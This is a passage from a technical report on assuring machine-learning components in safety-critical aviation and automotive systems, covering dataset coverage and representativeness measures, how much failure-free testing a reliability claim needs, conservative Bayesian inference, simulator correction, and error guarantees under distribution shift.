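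The procedure checks representativeness first. For each factor, the engineers need a target distribution of how often each value should occur. This should come from real-world data if possible, and otherwise from reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert knowledge. In this study the targets were assumptions based on expert knowledge. For example, the team assumed that the time until the aircraft are closest is uniformly distributed, since every encounter counts down at a steady rate. The team then divided each factor's range into bins, usually 100, and compared the data with the target.

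The chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether data fit a distribution, turned out to be useless here. With so many rows, even a trivial mismatch is statistically significant, and the test rejected a factor that matched its target almost perfectly. The team instead used two measures of how large the mismatch is:

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all bins of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the bin's share in the target and *Q* its share in the data. It rises sharply when the data lack something the target leads engineers to expect.
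- Cramér's V is the square root of χ²/*n*, where χ² is the chi-squared statistic and *n* the number of rows. Dividing by *n* stops the result from growing just because the dataset is large.

Suppose the other aircraft should be above in half of the encounters and below in half, but the split in the data is 90 to 10. The KL divergence is then 0.51 and Cramér's V is 0.8. The team counts a KL divergence of 0.5 or more as a failure, and likewise a Cramér's V of 0.4 or more. These limits are the team's own guidance, because EASA sets none.

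| Factor | Bins containing data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

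The altitude data fill nearly 90 percent of the bins but still fail on KL divergence. Most rows lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spreads them across 2,800 feet either way. The assumed target was probably too broad, since Stefani and colleagues accept that realistic encounters cluster at small differences in altitude. Empty bins also inflate the KL divergence, so the team requires every bin to contain at least one row before it relies on either measure.

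The team checks representativeness before completeness because correcting the distribution means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations. But adding rare combinations to make the dataset complete can distort its proportions, and this seems the more serious problem, since adding data to correct the distribution cannot remove combinations already in the dataset. Engineers therefore have to repeat both checks until the data pass.

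The August study stops after the first check. The team had described the second in April in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested the completeness of data from the vertical system. That system's five factors gave 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced two of the factors, the other aircraft's vertical rate and the system's previous advice, to a single value each, which left 192,000 combinations.

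The team then removed combinations that it considered harmless. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 530 feet in ten seconds. If the other aircraft is flying level and the closest approach is ten seconds away, the two can come within 100 feet vertically only if their altitudes already differ by less than about 630 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. Of the 76,416 combinations that remained, the data covered 2,001, or 2.62 percent.

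The two papers use somewhat different ranges, but the difference in coverage is still large. Altitude alone looked almost fully covered, yet the same kind of data contained hardly any of the combinations of altitude, vertical rate and time. The encounters follow similar paths, so recording more of them adds few new combinations.

Stefani and colleagues say that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for aircraft too far apart to collide in time, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart. Bad advice could turn one of them back towards the other, and testing is supposed to find out whether the system gives such advice.

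Engineers also choose the size of the bins. The team made each altitude bin 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and each time bin one second long. Wider bins would have given the same data a higher score, but gaps within a bin could have gone unnoticed. The team recommends narrower bins wherever small differences matter more to safety, although it used equal bins in this demonstration. Engineers who report coverage should therefore also report the bins and explain why they expect the system to behave similarly throughout each one.

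### Deriving the conditions from data

When experts cannot list all the conditions, recordings of real operation might supply them. In January 2026 Christensen and colleagues, from the same research centre, published a method for deriving an ODD from data. It surrounds each recorded point with a small region of "affinity", which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The typical spacing between neighbouring points determines the size of these regions.

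For a new condition, the method combines the affinities from all the recorded points as 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, where each α is the affinity from one point. Two points that each contribute 0.5 give a total of 0.75. If the total reaches a threshold, the condition counts as inside the ODD. When engineers also have examples of conditions that should be outside the ODD, the method shrinks nearby regions until the affinity at each example is low enough.

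Christensen and colleagues tried this on the two collision-avoidance systems, whose true ranges they knew, using 622,110 recorded points for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99 percent of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the threshold the team had calibrated, the method identified only 59 percent of the conditions in the vertical system's ODD and 46 percent of those in the horizontal system's. Much of what it missed had never occurred in the simulated flights.

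An operational design domain (ODD) derived from a dataset shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes acceptable ones that don't. It also cannot be used to prove that the dataset is complete, because a dataset will score well against an ODD derived from it, whatever the dataset is missing. The derived ODD is more useful for comparison with a list of conditions that experts have written independently. Any condition on the list but outside the derived ODD has little data.

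### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a broader search for methods through its Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which ran from 2022 to 2024 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to slides from EASA (2024), the researchers found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20. They tested these first on simple public datasets and then, where suitable, on aviation data, including data for a drone collision-avoidance system and photographs of damaged aircraft.

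Some methods worked within narrow limits. One searches for the broadest combinations of values that a dataset lacks, which suits data with a few well-defined categories. Speech was much harder, because the researchers wanted to compare recordings by meaning and none of the four numerical representations they tried captured it. For the aircraft photographs, they used a popular tool that checks for blur, darkness, odd sizes and duplicates. It found almost nothing wrong with the images of lightning damage, although the test set contained only three such images.

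In the executive summary of the *MLEAP* project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence a dataset's completeness and representativeness. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors. They describe the results as "fuzzy" and say experts have to interpret them, but they consider the methods useful for organising an assessment.

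EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* explains that an objective estimate of coverage requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data are meant to represent. This is the main difficulty, and it is more basic than a lack of software. The drone system is unusual because lookup tables define all its inputs, whereas nobody has such a table for the ways an aircraft can be damaged or a controller can speak.

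### One example of each

Combinatorial coverage counts a combination as covered after a single example. This makes sense for much conventional software, where a fault appears every time the same inputs occur. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that a model learns from repetition, so one example may not affect its behaviour.

The team, from NIST and Virginia Tech, measured how often combinations occurred in training data and how an uneven spread, or skew, affected performance. Using an open dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms, they found that skew could improve or worsen performance. Standard methods for ranking feature importance did not predict its effect. Adding more data did not always fix a skewed dataset, so a developer cannot assume that collecting more of everything will work. This was a pilot study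 on one dataset, so it does not show how common these effects are.

One example is also not enough for testing. If a detector misses one in five partly hidden children at night, it has an 80 percent chance of passing a test with one such image, and the combination counts as covered whether it passes or not. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety in their April paper.

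### Counting neurons instead

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing operating conditions by measuring activity inside the model. Neuron coverage counts the neurons that a test set activates, so it does not require labels for conditions such as weather. These researchers hope that neurons left inactive by the tests indicate untested behaviour.

The evidence for this is weak. According to Cody and colleagues, Li and others argued that neuron coverage does not correlate with a network's errors on natural inputs. The experiment with rotated digits was partly a reply to that critique, but it measured coverage of image features, not neurons. It therefore supports listing conditions but provides little support for neuron coverage.

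Higher neuron coverage may not be a sensible goal. *The Good and the Bad* (2022), a study of neuron coverage as a validation technique, found that test data from inside the ODD can achieve only limited coverage. Testers who want more have to use inputs that the system should never receive. Sahu and Carlan did something similar when they altered images until their stop-sign detector produced every missing pattern of neuron activity. The detector missed 98.33 percent of the signs in the altered images. This could mean that the detector has a serious weakness or that the images no longer looked like anything on a road, and we can't tell which from the coverage figure.

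The MLEAP researchers also tried neuron coverage on the photographs of damaged aircraft. When they added artificially varied images, the pattern of neuron activity barely changed, and they concluded that the model was not learning from the added images. This result is useful for understanding the model, but it does not show which kinds of damage are missing from the data. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that there is still no universally accepted way to measure structural coverage of a learned component.

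### Finding known gaps

Measuring the operating conditions directly is most useful for finding gaps. The program that Stefani and colleagues used in April can list all 74,415 combinations missing from their data. Engineers can turn each one back into an altitude, a vertical rate and a time, run it in the simulator and add the result to the dataset. Although a score of 2.62 percent is very weak evidence of safety, engineers can use the list to plan further tests in detail.

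Thomas and Conrad recommend a similar approach for trains. Engineers would divide the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", check that the training data represent each one properly, and test the model separately in each. If data for one are missing, a reviewer can name the exact conditions and ask the developer to collect examples or to stop the train from running in them.

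## How much test data does a failure-rate claim need, and can simulation supply it?

A dataset can cover every listed condition and still not show how often a system will fail. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need tests drawn from the operational profile. If the tests come from a different mix of conditions, engineers can sometimes reweight the results. But the simplest calculation assumes that the tests match that profile and that none of them failed.

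Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs. It passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is 5 percent or less, a system with failure rate *p* would rarely pass every test. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, this bound is very close to 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

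| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 100 inputs | 299 |
| Fewer than one failure in 10,000 inputs | about 30,000 |
| Fewer deaths per mile than US human drivers in 2013 (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours |

A single failure raises the number of tests required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and two raise it to 6.3/*p*. A detector that fails once in 30,000 tests therefore supports a claim of one failure in about 6,300, rather than the one in 10,000 it would support with no failures.

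The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, at most one such test in 20 would finish without a failure. This does not mean the system has a 95 percent chance of meeting the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to meet it before anyone tested it.

The unit of the failure rate also matters. At ten images a second, one failure in 10,000 images is about one every 17 minutes, so 30,000 passes are weak evidence about an hour of driving.

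The mileage in the table comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. It concluded that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. A large commercial fleet can cover 275 million miles much faster, but by then somebody has already decided that the cars are safe enough to carry passengers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, so the miles also have to come from one version.

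### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli made the same calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

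The two NASA researchers then considered reliability growth models as a way to reduce testing. These models extrapolate from the improvement engineers see as they find and fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running time.

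Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes only 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. Somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct, which for a learned component usually means labelling more data.

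In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*) for that observer. This chance is 50% when *s* equals *t*, so the observer must see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

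They also asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. A company's record gives limited help. If its last ten products all met their targets, and the observer began with no opinion about the company, the chance that the next one will meet its target is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

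Engineers can test redundant parts separately and multiply their failure rates only if the parts fail independently. If a camera system fails once in 10,000 hours and a radar system once in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even software versions written by separate teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Similarly, heavy rain can impair both a camera and a radar. To measure how often the two fail together, engineers would still have to test the whole system for a billion hours.

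These arguments treat the program as a black box, so they apply to a neural network as much as to handwritten code. The problem is arguably worse for a network, because engineers who can't test conventional software for long enough can at least inspect its design. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, observe that machine learning rules out most established methods and so makes operational testing more important. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

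### When 30,000 tests count as fewer

The 3/*p* rule requires independent tests, and consecutive video frames are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this kind of dependence with two numbers: the overall probability of failure and the probability λ that a test fails when the previous one failed.

In a model of this kind, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), so a failure-free test needs about 3/[*p*(1 − λ)] frames. If λ is 0.9, the 30,000 frames become 300,000. Even this understates the number needed, because frames from one drive share the same road, weather and camera as well as the same pedestrian. The cautious choice is to count each drive as one test, or for SMIRK, each scripted walk.

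Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence. If 20 candidate models all fail slightly too often, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent, assuming their results are independent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the developers need ln(20/0.05)/*p* tests, or about 6/*p*, twice as many as for a single model.

More tests are needed if each result influences the next design. Ten rounds of pass or fail can lead developers to any of about 1,000 different models, and allowing for all of them takes about 10/*p* tests. That number is still practical, but it is enough only if the developers learn nothing except "pass" or "fail". If they look at the images that the model got wrong, nobody can count the models they might have built in response. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues,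 2024), a joint report from EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warns that developers must carefully control the testing of several models on one test set, or they may invalidate the guarantees that the testing was supposed to give.

Wrong labels limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests. The eye-scan study in the AMLAS guidance showed how much a model's measured errors can depend on the way specialists settle their disagreements.

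False failures are easy to find, because engineers can re-examine every image on which the model and the label disagree. False passes are more dangerous because nobody looks at them again. If the labeller and the detector both miss a person in deep shadow, the test records a correct answer. If labellers overlook half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, a test with no recorded failures would need 6/*p* images instead of 3/*p* to support a claimed failure rate of *p*. Automatic labelling tools may make this worse, since a tool and a detector trained on similar data are likely to overlook similar people. Relabelling a sample of the passes, using people who have not seen the original answers, would give some idea of the size of the problem.

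### Why theory cannot replace the test set

In learning theory, a generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a model's error on new data will not greatly exceed its error on the training data. If such bounds were tight, developers could use the training data as evidence and would need few tests.

The simplest bound uses the same arithmetic as the 20 candidate models. Training means choosing one model from all those the network could become, so the developers have to allow for all of them. A network with 7.5 million parameters, about the size of SMIRK's detector, has 2 to the power of 240 million possible settings if each parameter uses 32 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 166 million. To guarantee fewer than one failure in 10,000, a model with no training errors would need 166 million divided by 0.0001, or roughly 1.7 trillion, independent training examples.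 A fresh test set needs 30,000 examples, because the model has already been chosen and is the only one to check.

Real networks do far better than this bound suggests, because training does not pick among the possible settings at random. More refined bounds account for how a particular network was built and trained, but they have generally remained too loose for the error rates in safety targets. The development process that EASA and Daedalean drew up includes generalisation guarantees, but developers still evaluate the trained model on a separate test set. Cima and colleagues add that any guarantee about unseen data requires the inputs in operation to fit the distribution identified during development.

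### Starting from a partial belief

Littlewood and Strigini's observer had no prior opinion, but real assessors usually know something about the system. They may have inspected the design, verified a simple backup system or watched similar products in service. Bayesian inference expresses such knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when the data contain few or no failures, the details that an assessor makes up can decide the result.

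Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor makes two statements:

- With confidence θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- The failure rate cannot be lower than some tiny floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. When there are no failures, this worst case has only two possibilities. Either the system only just meets the goal ε, with probability θ, or its failure rate is just above the claimed bound *p*. Each failure-free mile shifts the odds slightly towards the better system. The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent, after about

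*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

failure-free miles.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question. The claim is that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, and the engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower than theirs.

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
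| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | 0 |

The figures for 10 and 90 percent come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula. A prior confidence of 50 percent gives almost the same answer as RAND's 275 million miles. At 95 percent, the assessor needs no road testing because the prior confidence already exceeds the confidence required. CBI therefore reduces the test miles needed only to the extent that other evidence has already shown the car to be very safe, and that evidence needs as much scrutiny as the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a backup system that does not use machine learning and is simple enough to verify. A prior confidence of 90 percent in such an ambitious goal would be hard to defend for a pedestrian detector on its own.

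CBI also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however much testing is done, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. Failures also increase the amount of testing required. By RAND's method, supporting a claim that self-driving cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. With the 43 deaths expected over that distance, CBI requires 79 billion miles, even if the assessor began with 90 percent confidence.

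The test mileage needed becomes practical for modest targets. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one per 10,000 miles needs about 830 failure-free miles to claim a rate below one per 1,000, compared with 3,000 by the 3/*p* rule. Farm and warehouse vehicles might have targets in this range.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, adapt CBI to learned components. They propose basing the prior belief on development work, such as formal checks that small input changes don't change the network's answer, and on generalisation bounds. They acknowledge that the published theorems assume independent tests, a fixed system and an unchanging operational profile, and list justifying these assumptions as an open problem.

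The testing a car needs in a new city depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the city is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million clean miles in city A and the company wants to operate in city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, the car needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence it needs 19 million miles in city B, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, which is more than city A required. This seemingly paradoxical result arises because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the car in city A but has only a comparison between the cities to go on for city B. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops another version of CBI, which gives the earlier miles less weight.

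### The cost of a vague failure log

CBI can mislead an assessor whose records lack detail, even though it is designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by letting a dangerous plan through.

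In their example, the monitor passes enough tests to reach 95 percent confidence and then fails once. If the log records only a "failure", a finite number of further clean tests restores that confidence, but if it records a "false alarm", the confidence can drop to zero and stay there regardless of further tests. This happens because the assessor assumed a minimum total failure rate but no minimum for each kind of failure. In the worst case consistent with that assumption, a good monitor never raises false alarms, so a single one proves that the monitor is bad.

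It is implausible that a good monitor never raises a false alarm, so the drop to zero is best read as a sign of unstated assumptions. The assessor can avoid the drop by giving evidence that each kind of failure has some minimum rate, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁵. But the assessor using the log without failure types would not have noticed that this evidence was missing. Salako and Muhammad conclude that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be conservative.

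### Weighting robustness by the operational profile

CBI takes failure counts as given. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tries to get more information from each labelled example by testing the model on small variations of it. It then estimates the probability that the model will misclassify the next random input.

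The method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that everything inside it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from the data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. This is the operational profile.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and record the share that the model gets wrong.
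4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, and add up the results.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that sorts points in a square into two classes. With the square divided into 62,500 cells, the average error rate is 0.30 percent if all cells count equally and 0.49 percent if they are weighted by the operational profile. The weighted figure is higher because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common, a pattern that a plain robustness score would not reflect.

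On the ordinary test set, however, the same model got 1.8 percent wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate. The two figures should roughly agree if the test data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes. One possible reason for the gap is that, in cells with no labelled examples, the method takes the model's own most common answer as the correct label. A model that is wrong throughout such a cell would receive a perfect score for it. For a safety case, the test error is the safer figure to use until somebody explains the difference.

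Images have too many possible cells to check, so the team compresses each image into a few numbers, estimates the operational profile from those, and tests a random sample of small regions around known images. They tried this on pictures from a simulated underwater vehicle and on traffic signs seen by a real wheeled robot. For the robot, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes, lowered average precision on the signs from 0.98 to about 0.81. The estimates indicated that too large a drop in precision could make the model less reliable overall.

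Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions, which is more openness than most such methods offer:

- Every example has a stable correct label within some distance, which the data reveal.
- The dataset follows the operational profile.
- All inputs in a small enough cell share one label.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are evenly spread within a cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent.
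- For images, the choice of which regions to test is the main source of uncertainty.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet in practice because, as the team notes, developers often balance their training data on purpose. The method also explores only images close to those already collected, so a kind of pedestrian missing from the dataset gets almost no weight, however often the model would fail on it.

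### A simulated test as a claim about reality

Simulation seems to supply enough test data. According to Zhao and colleagues, by 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Ten billion miles is 36 times the distance RAND's calculation requires.

Testing without a failure in a simulator puts an upper bound only on the system's failure rate in that simulator. To apply the bound to real roads, engineers must also show that the results transfer, and they can't do that by simulating more miles. If the simulator doesn't reproduce glare from wet asphalt, for example, the car could pass any number of simulated tests and still fail on wet roads. To show that everything missing from the simulator causes less than one failure per million miles, engineers would need about 3 million failure-free miles on real roads.

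The same applies to synthetic test images. The rail model's poor results in artificial fog were a good reason to investigate fog. But engineers could have used the size of the drop to estimate performance in real fog only if they had compared the artificial fog with photographs of real fog.

### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

Engineers can measure how well results transfer by running the same scenario in both worlds. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use such pairs to correct a large simulated sample. The technique, called control variates, is an old one in statistics. The corrected estimate is

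real average + β × (average of the extra simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs).

Suppose the engineers want to know how close a car typically comes to other vehicles. The scenarios they drove for real may, by chance, have been easier than usual. The simulator can reveal this, because the paired simulated runs will also look easier than the much larger set of extra runs. The formula then lowers the real average accordingly. The simulator does not have to be accurate. If it makes every gap look two metres too wide, the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

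How much simulation helps depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real results. With *n* pairs and *k* extra simulated runs, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*). Even unlimited simulation cannot reduce this factor below 1 − ρ², so each pair can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) real tests.

| Correlation between simulated and real results | Most real tests that one pair can replace |
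|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 0.43 | 1.2 |
| 0.07 | 1.005 |

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, tested the method with real driving records and a simulator that uses a neural network to reconstruct recorded scenes. For intersections, they had 138 paired runs, with a correlation above 0.9, and 781 extra simulated runs. The correction lowered the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle from 10.56 with real runs alone to 9.59, a less reassuring result, and reduced the variance of the estimate by 83 percent. Without simulation, the team would have needed 807 real runs to be equally precise.

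The result was very different for a four-legged robot. The team measured how well it followed speed commands in 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, then added 400 more simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3 percent. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left 150 pairs for the estimate, so its variance was only about 6 percent lower than without simulation.

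### Where the correction fails

The method estimates averages, while a safety case is mostly about rare events. A car can keep a comfortable average distance and still occasionally come much too close. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the method to the worst cases.

Pairing real runs with simulated ones does not help estimate a collision rate directly if none of the 138 real runs contains a collision, because every real result is then the same and there is no correlation to measure. The engineers then have only the zero-failure bound, which is an upper limit of about 2 percent on the collision rate per run. Pairing helps most with quantities that vary from run to run, such as distance, and least with the most serious failures, such as collisions.

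In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used a simpler simulator, in which other road users follow fixed paths, to predict the results of one in which they react. For near misses, measured as the share of intersection scenarios with less than one second to a collision, the correlation was about 0.43. At that correlation, each paired test would provide at most as much information as 1.2 unpaired tests. Both sets of results came from simulation.

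The extra simulated runs must also come from the same mix of scenarios as the real ones. Companies often fill their simulators with difficult or unusual cases, which is sensible for finding faults. Using such a collection in this formula would make the real runs look easier than they were and distort the correction.

A learned simulator may also match real driving less closely after the driving software changes. Nvidia's simulator reconstructs scenes from recordings and has to generate new camera images whenever the simulated car leaves the recorded path. In the experiment, the same software controlled the real and simulated cars. A new version would make different decisions and could take the car off that path more often, so the high correlation might not last. Engineers would have to collect new pairs to find out. Luo and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

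Simulation can also affect evidence that appears to come entirely from the road. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. To label the event, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. The answer depends on their model and may not be definitive. A recording can directly show that the monitor wrongly let a dangerous plan through, but the label on every intervention, whether justified or a false alarm, comes from a simulation.

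## What can be guaranteed when operation differs from the test data?

As the SMIRK example showed, a detector's failure rate can change with the mix of images it receives. How much engineers can still guarantee depends on what has changed. For a pedestrian detector there are three possibilities:

- The inputs change (covariate shift). The car drives more at night, but the correct answer for any given image is the same as before.
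- The class frequencies change (label shift). On a road past a school, more of the images contain pedestrians, but the pedestrians look the same.
- The relation between an input and its correct answer changes (concept shift). A regulator decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, so the correct answer for some images is now different.

Label shift changes how likely a detection is to be correct, but not the share of pedestrians that the detector misses. Suppose the detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of images without pedestrians. If one image in ten contains a pedestrian, fewer than 1 percent of detections are false. If only one in 1,000 does, about half of detections are false.

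Concept shift is the hardest to notice because the images look just as they did before. Engineers could collect millions of new images without seeing anything unusual, and would find the problem only if they labelled them.

### More driving at night

Suppose the detector gets 0.1 percent of daytime images and 5 percent of night images wrong. Night images make up 5 percent of the test set but 40 percent of the images in operation. The overall error rates are:

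- in the test, 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%
- in operation, 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5% = 2.06%

The error rate in operation is six times the test result.

Engineers who know the new mix of conditions can correct for it by reweighting the test images. Each image's weight is its condition's share of operation divided by that condition's share of the test. A night image has a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8, and a daytime image has a weight of 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63. The weighted error rate is 2.06 percent, which is the correct rate for the new mix.

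This figure is less reliable than it looks because a test set of 1,000 images contains only 50 night images, and the detector will get two or three of them wrong on average. The reweighted estimate will typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points. There is also an 8 percent chance that the detector gets all 50 right, which would make the estimate around 0.06 percent.

The weights also assume that night in the test data resembles night in operation. If the test images come from lit streets and the cars drive on unlit lanes, multiplying by eight does not correct for the difference. Engineers can treat lit and unlit roads as separate conditions, but each condition then has even fewer images.

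Reweighting can't correct for snow if the test set contains no images of it. The weight for snow would be its share of operation divided by its share of the test set, which is zero, and there are no results on snow to multiply by that weight. If snow makes up 1 percent of the images in operation, it could contribute between 0 and 1 percentage points to the error rate.

Overlap means that anything that can occur in operation can also occur in the test data. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, explain that overlap and covariate shift together are enough to estimate the error in a new setting. They add that nobody can verify covariate shift statistically without labels from that setting.

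Conformal prediction has similar limits. The model returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and engineers use labelled examples to make the sets large enough that, say, 95 percent contain the correct answer. The guarantee holds for any model, but only if those examples and the inputs in operation come from the same distribution. If the sets contain the correct answer for 97 percent of daytime images and 57 percent of night images, the overall figure is 95 percent in the test mix but 81 percent in operation. Weighting the examples can restore the 95 percent if engineers know the right weights, but again there is no weight for snow. A guarantee of 99.99 percent also requires at least 9,999 labelled examples, because with fewer the method has to return every possible answer.

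### A bound for any shift

Learning theorists have looked for guarantees that do not require engineers to list the conditions and their frequencies. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Here the source domain is the test setting and the target domain is the new one:

target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + λ

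The source error is the model's error rate in the original setting, which engineers can measure. The divergence measures how much the two domains differ with respect to a class of models, such as all networks with a given structure. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on both domains.

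The proof compares the detector with that best model. The detector's target error is at most the best model's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target images. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source images plus half the divergence. Two models can disagree on a source image only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

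Engineers can estimate the divergence without target labels, because it depends only on whether models' predictions agree with each other. They usually do this by training a classifier to distinguish source images from target images. If it performs poorly, the domains differ little in ways that such models can detect. But finding the best classifier is intractable for neural networks, and Breitholtz and Johansson point out that an imperfect search underestimates the divergence. An upper bound that uses this estimate may therefore be too low.

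Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain, because λ includes an error rate on that domain. Engineers with enough of these labels could test the detector on them instead. Without labels, they can only assume that λ is small, which is often reasonable for a pedestrian detector moving from day to night but can't be verified.

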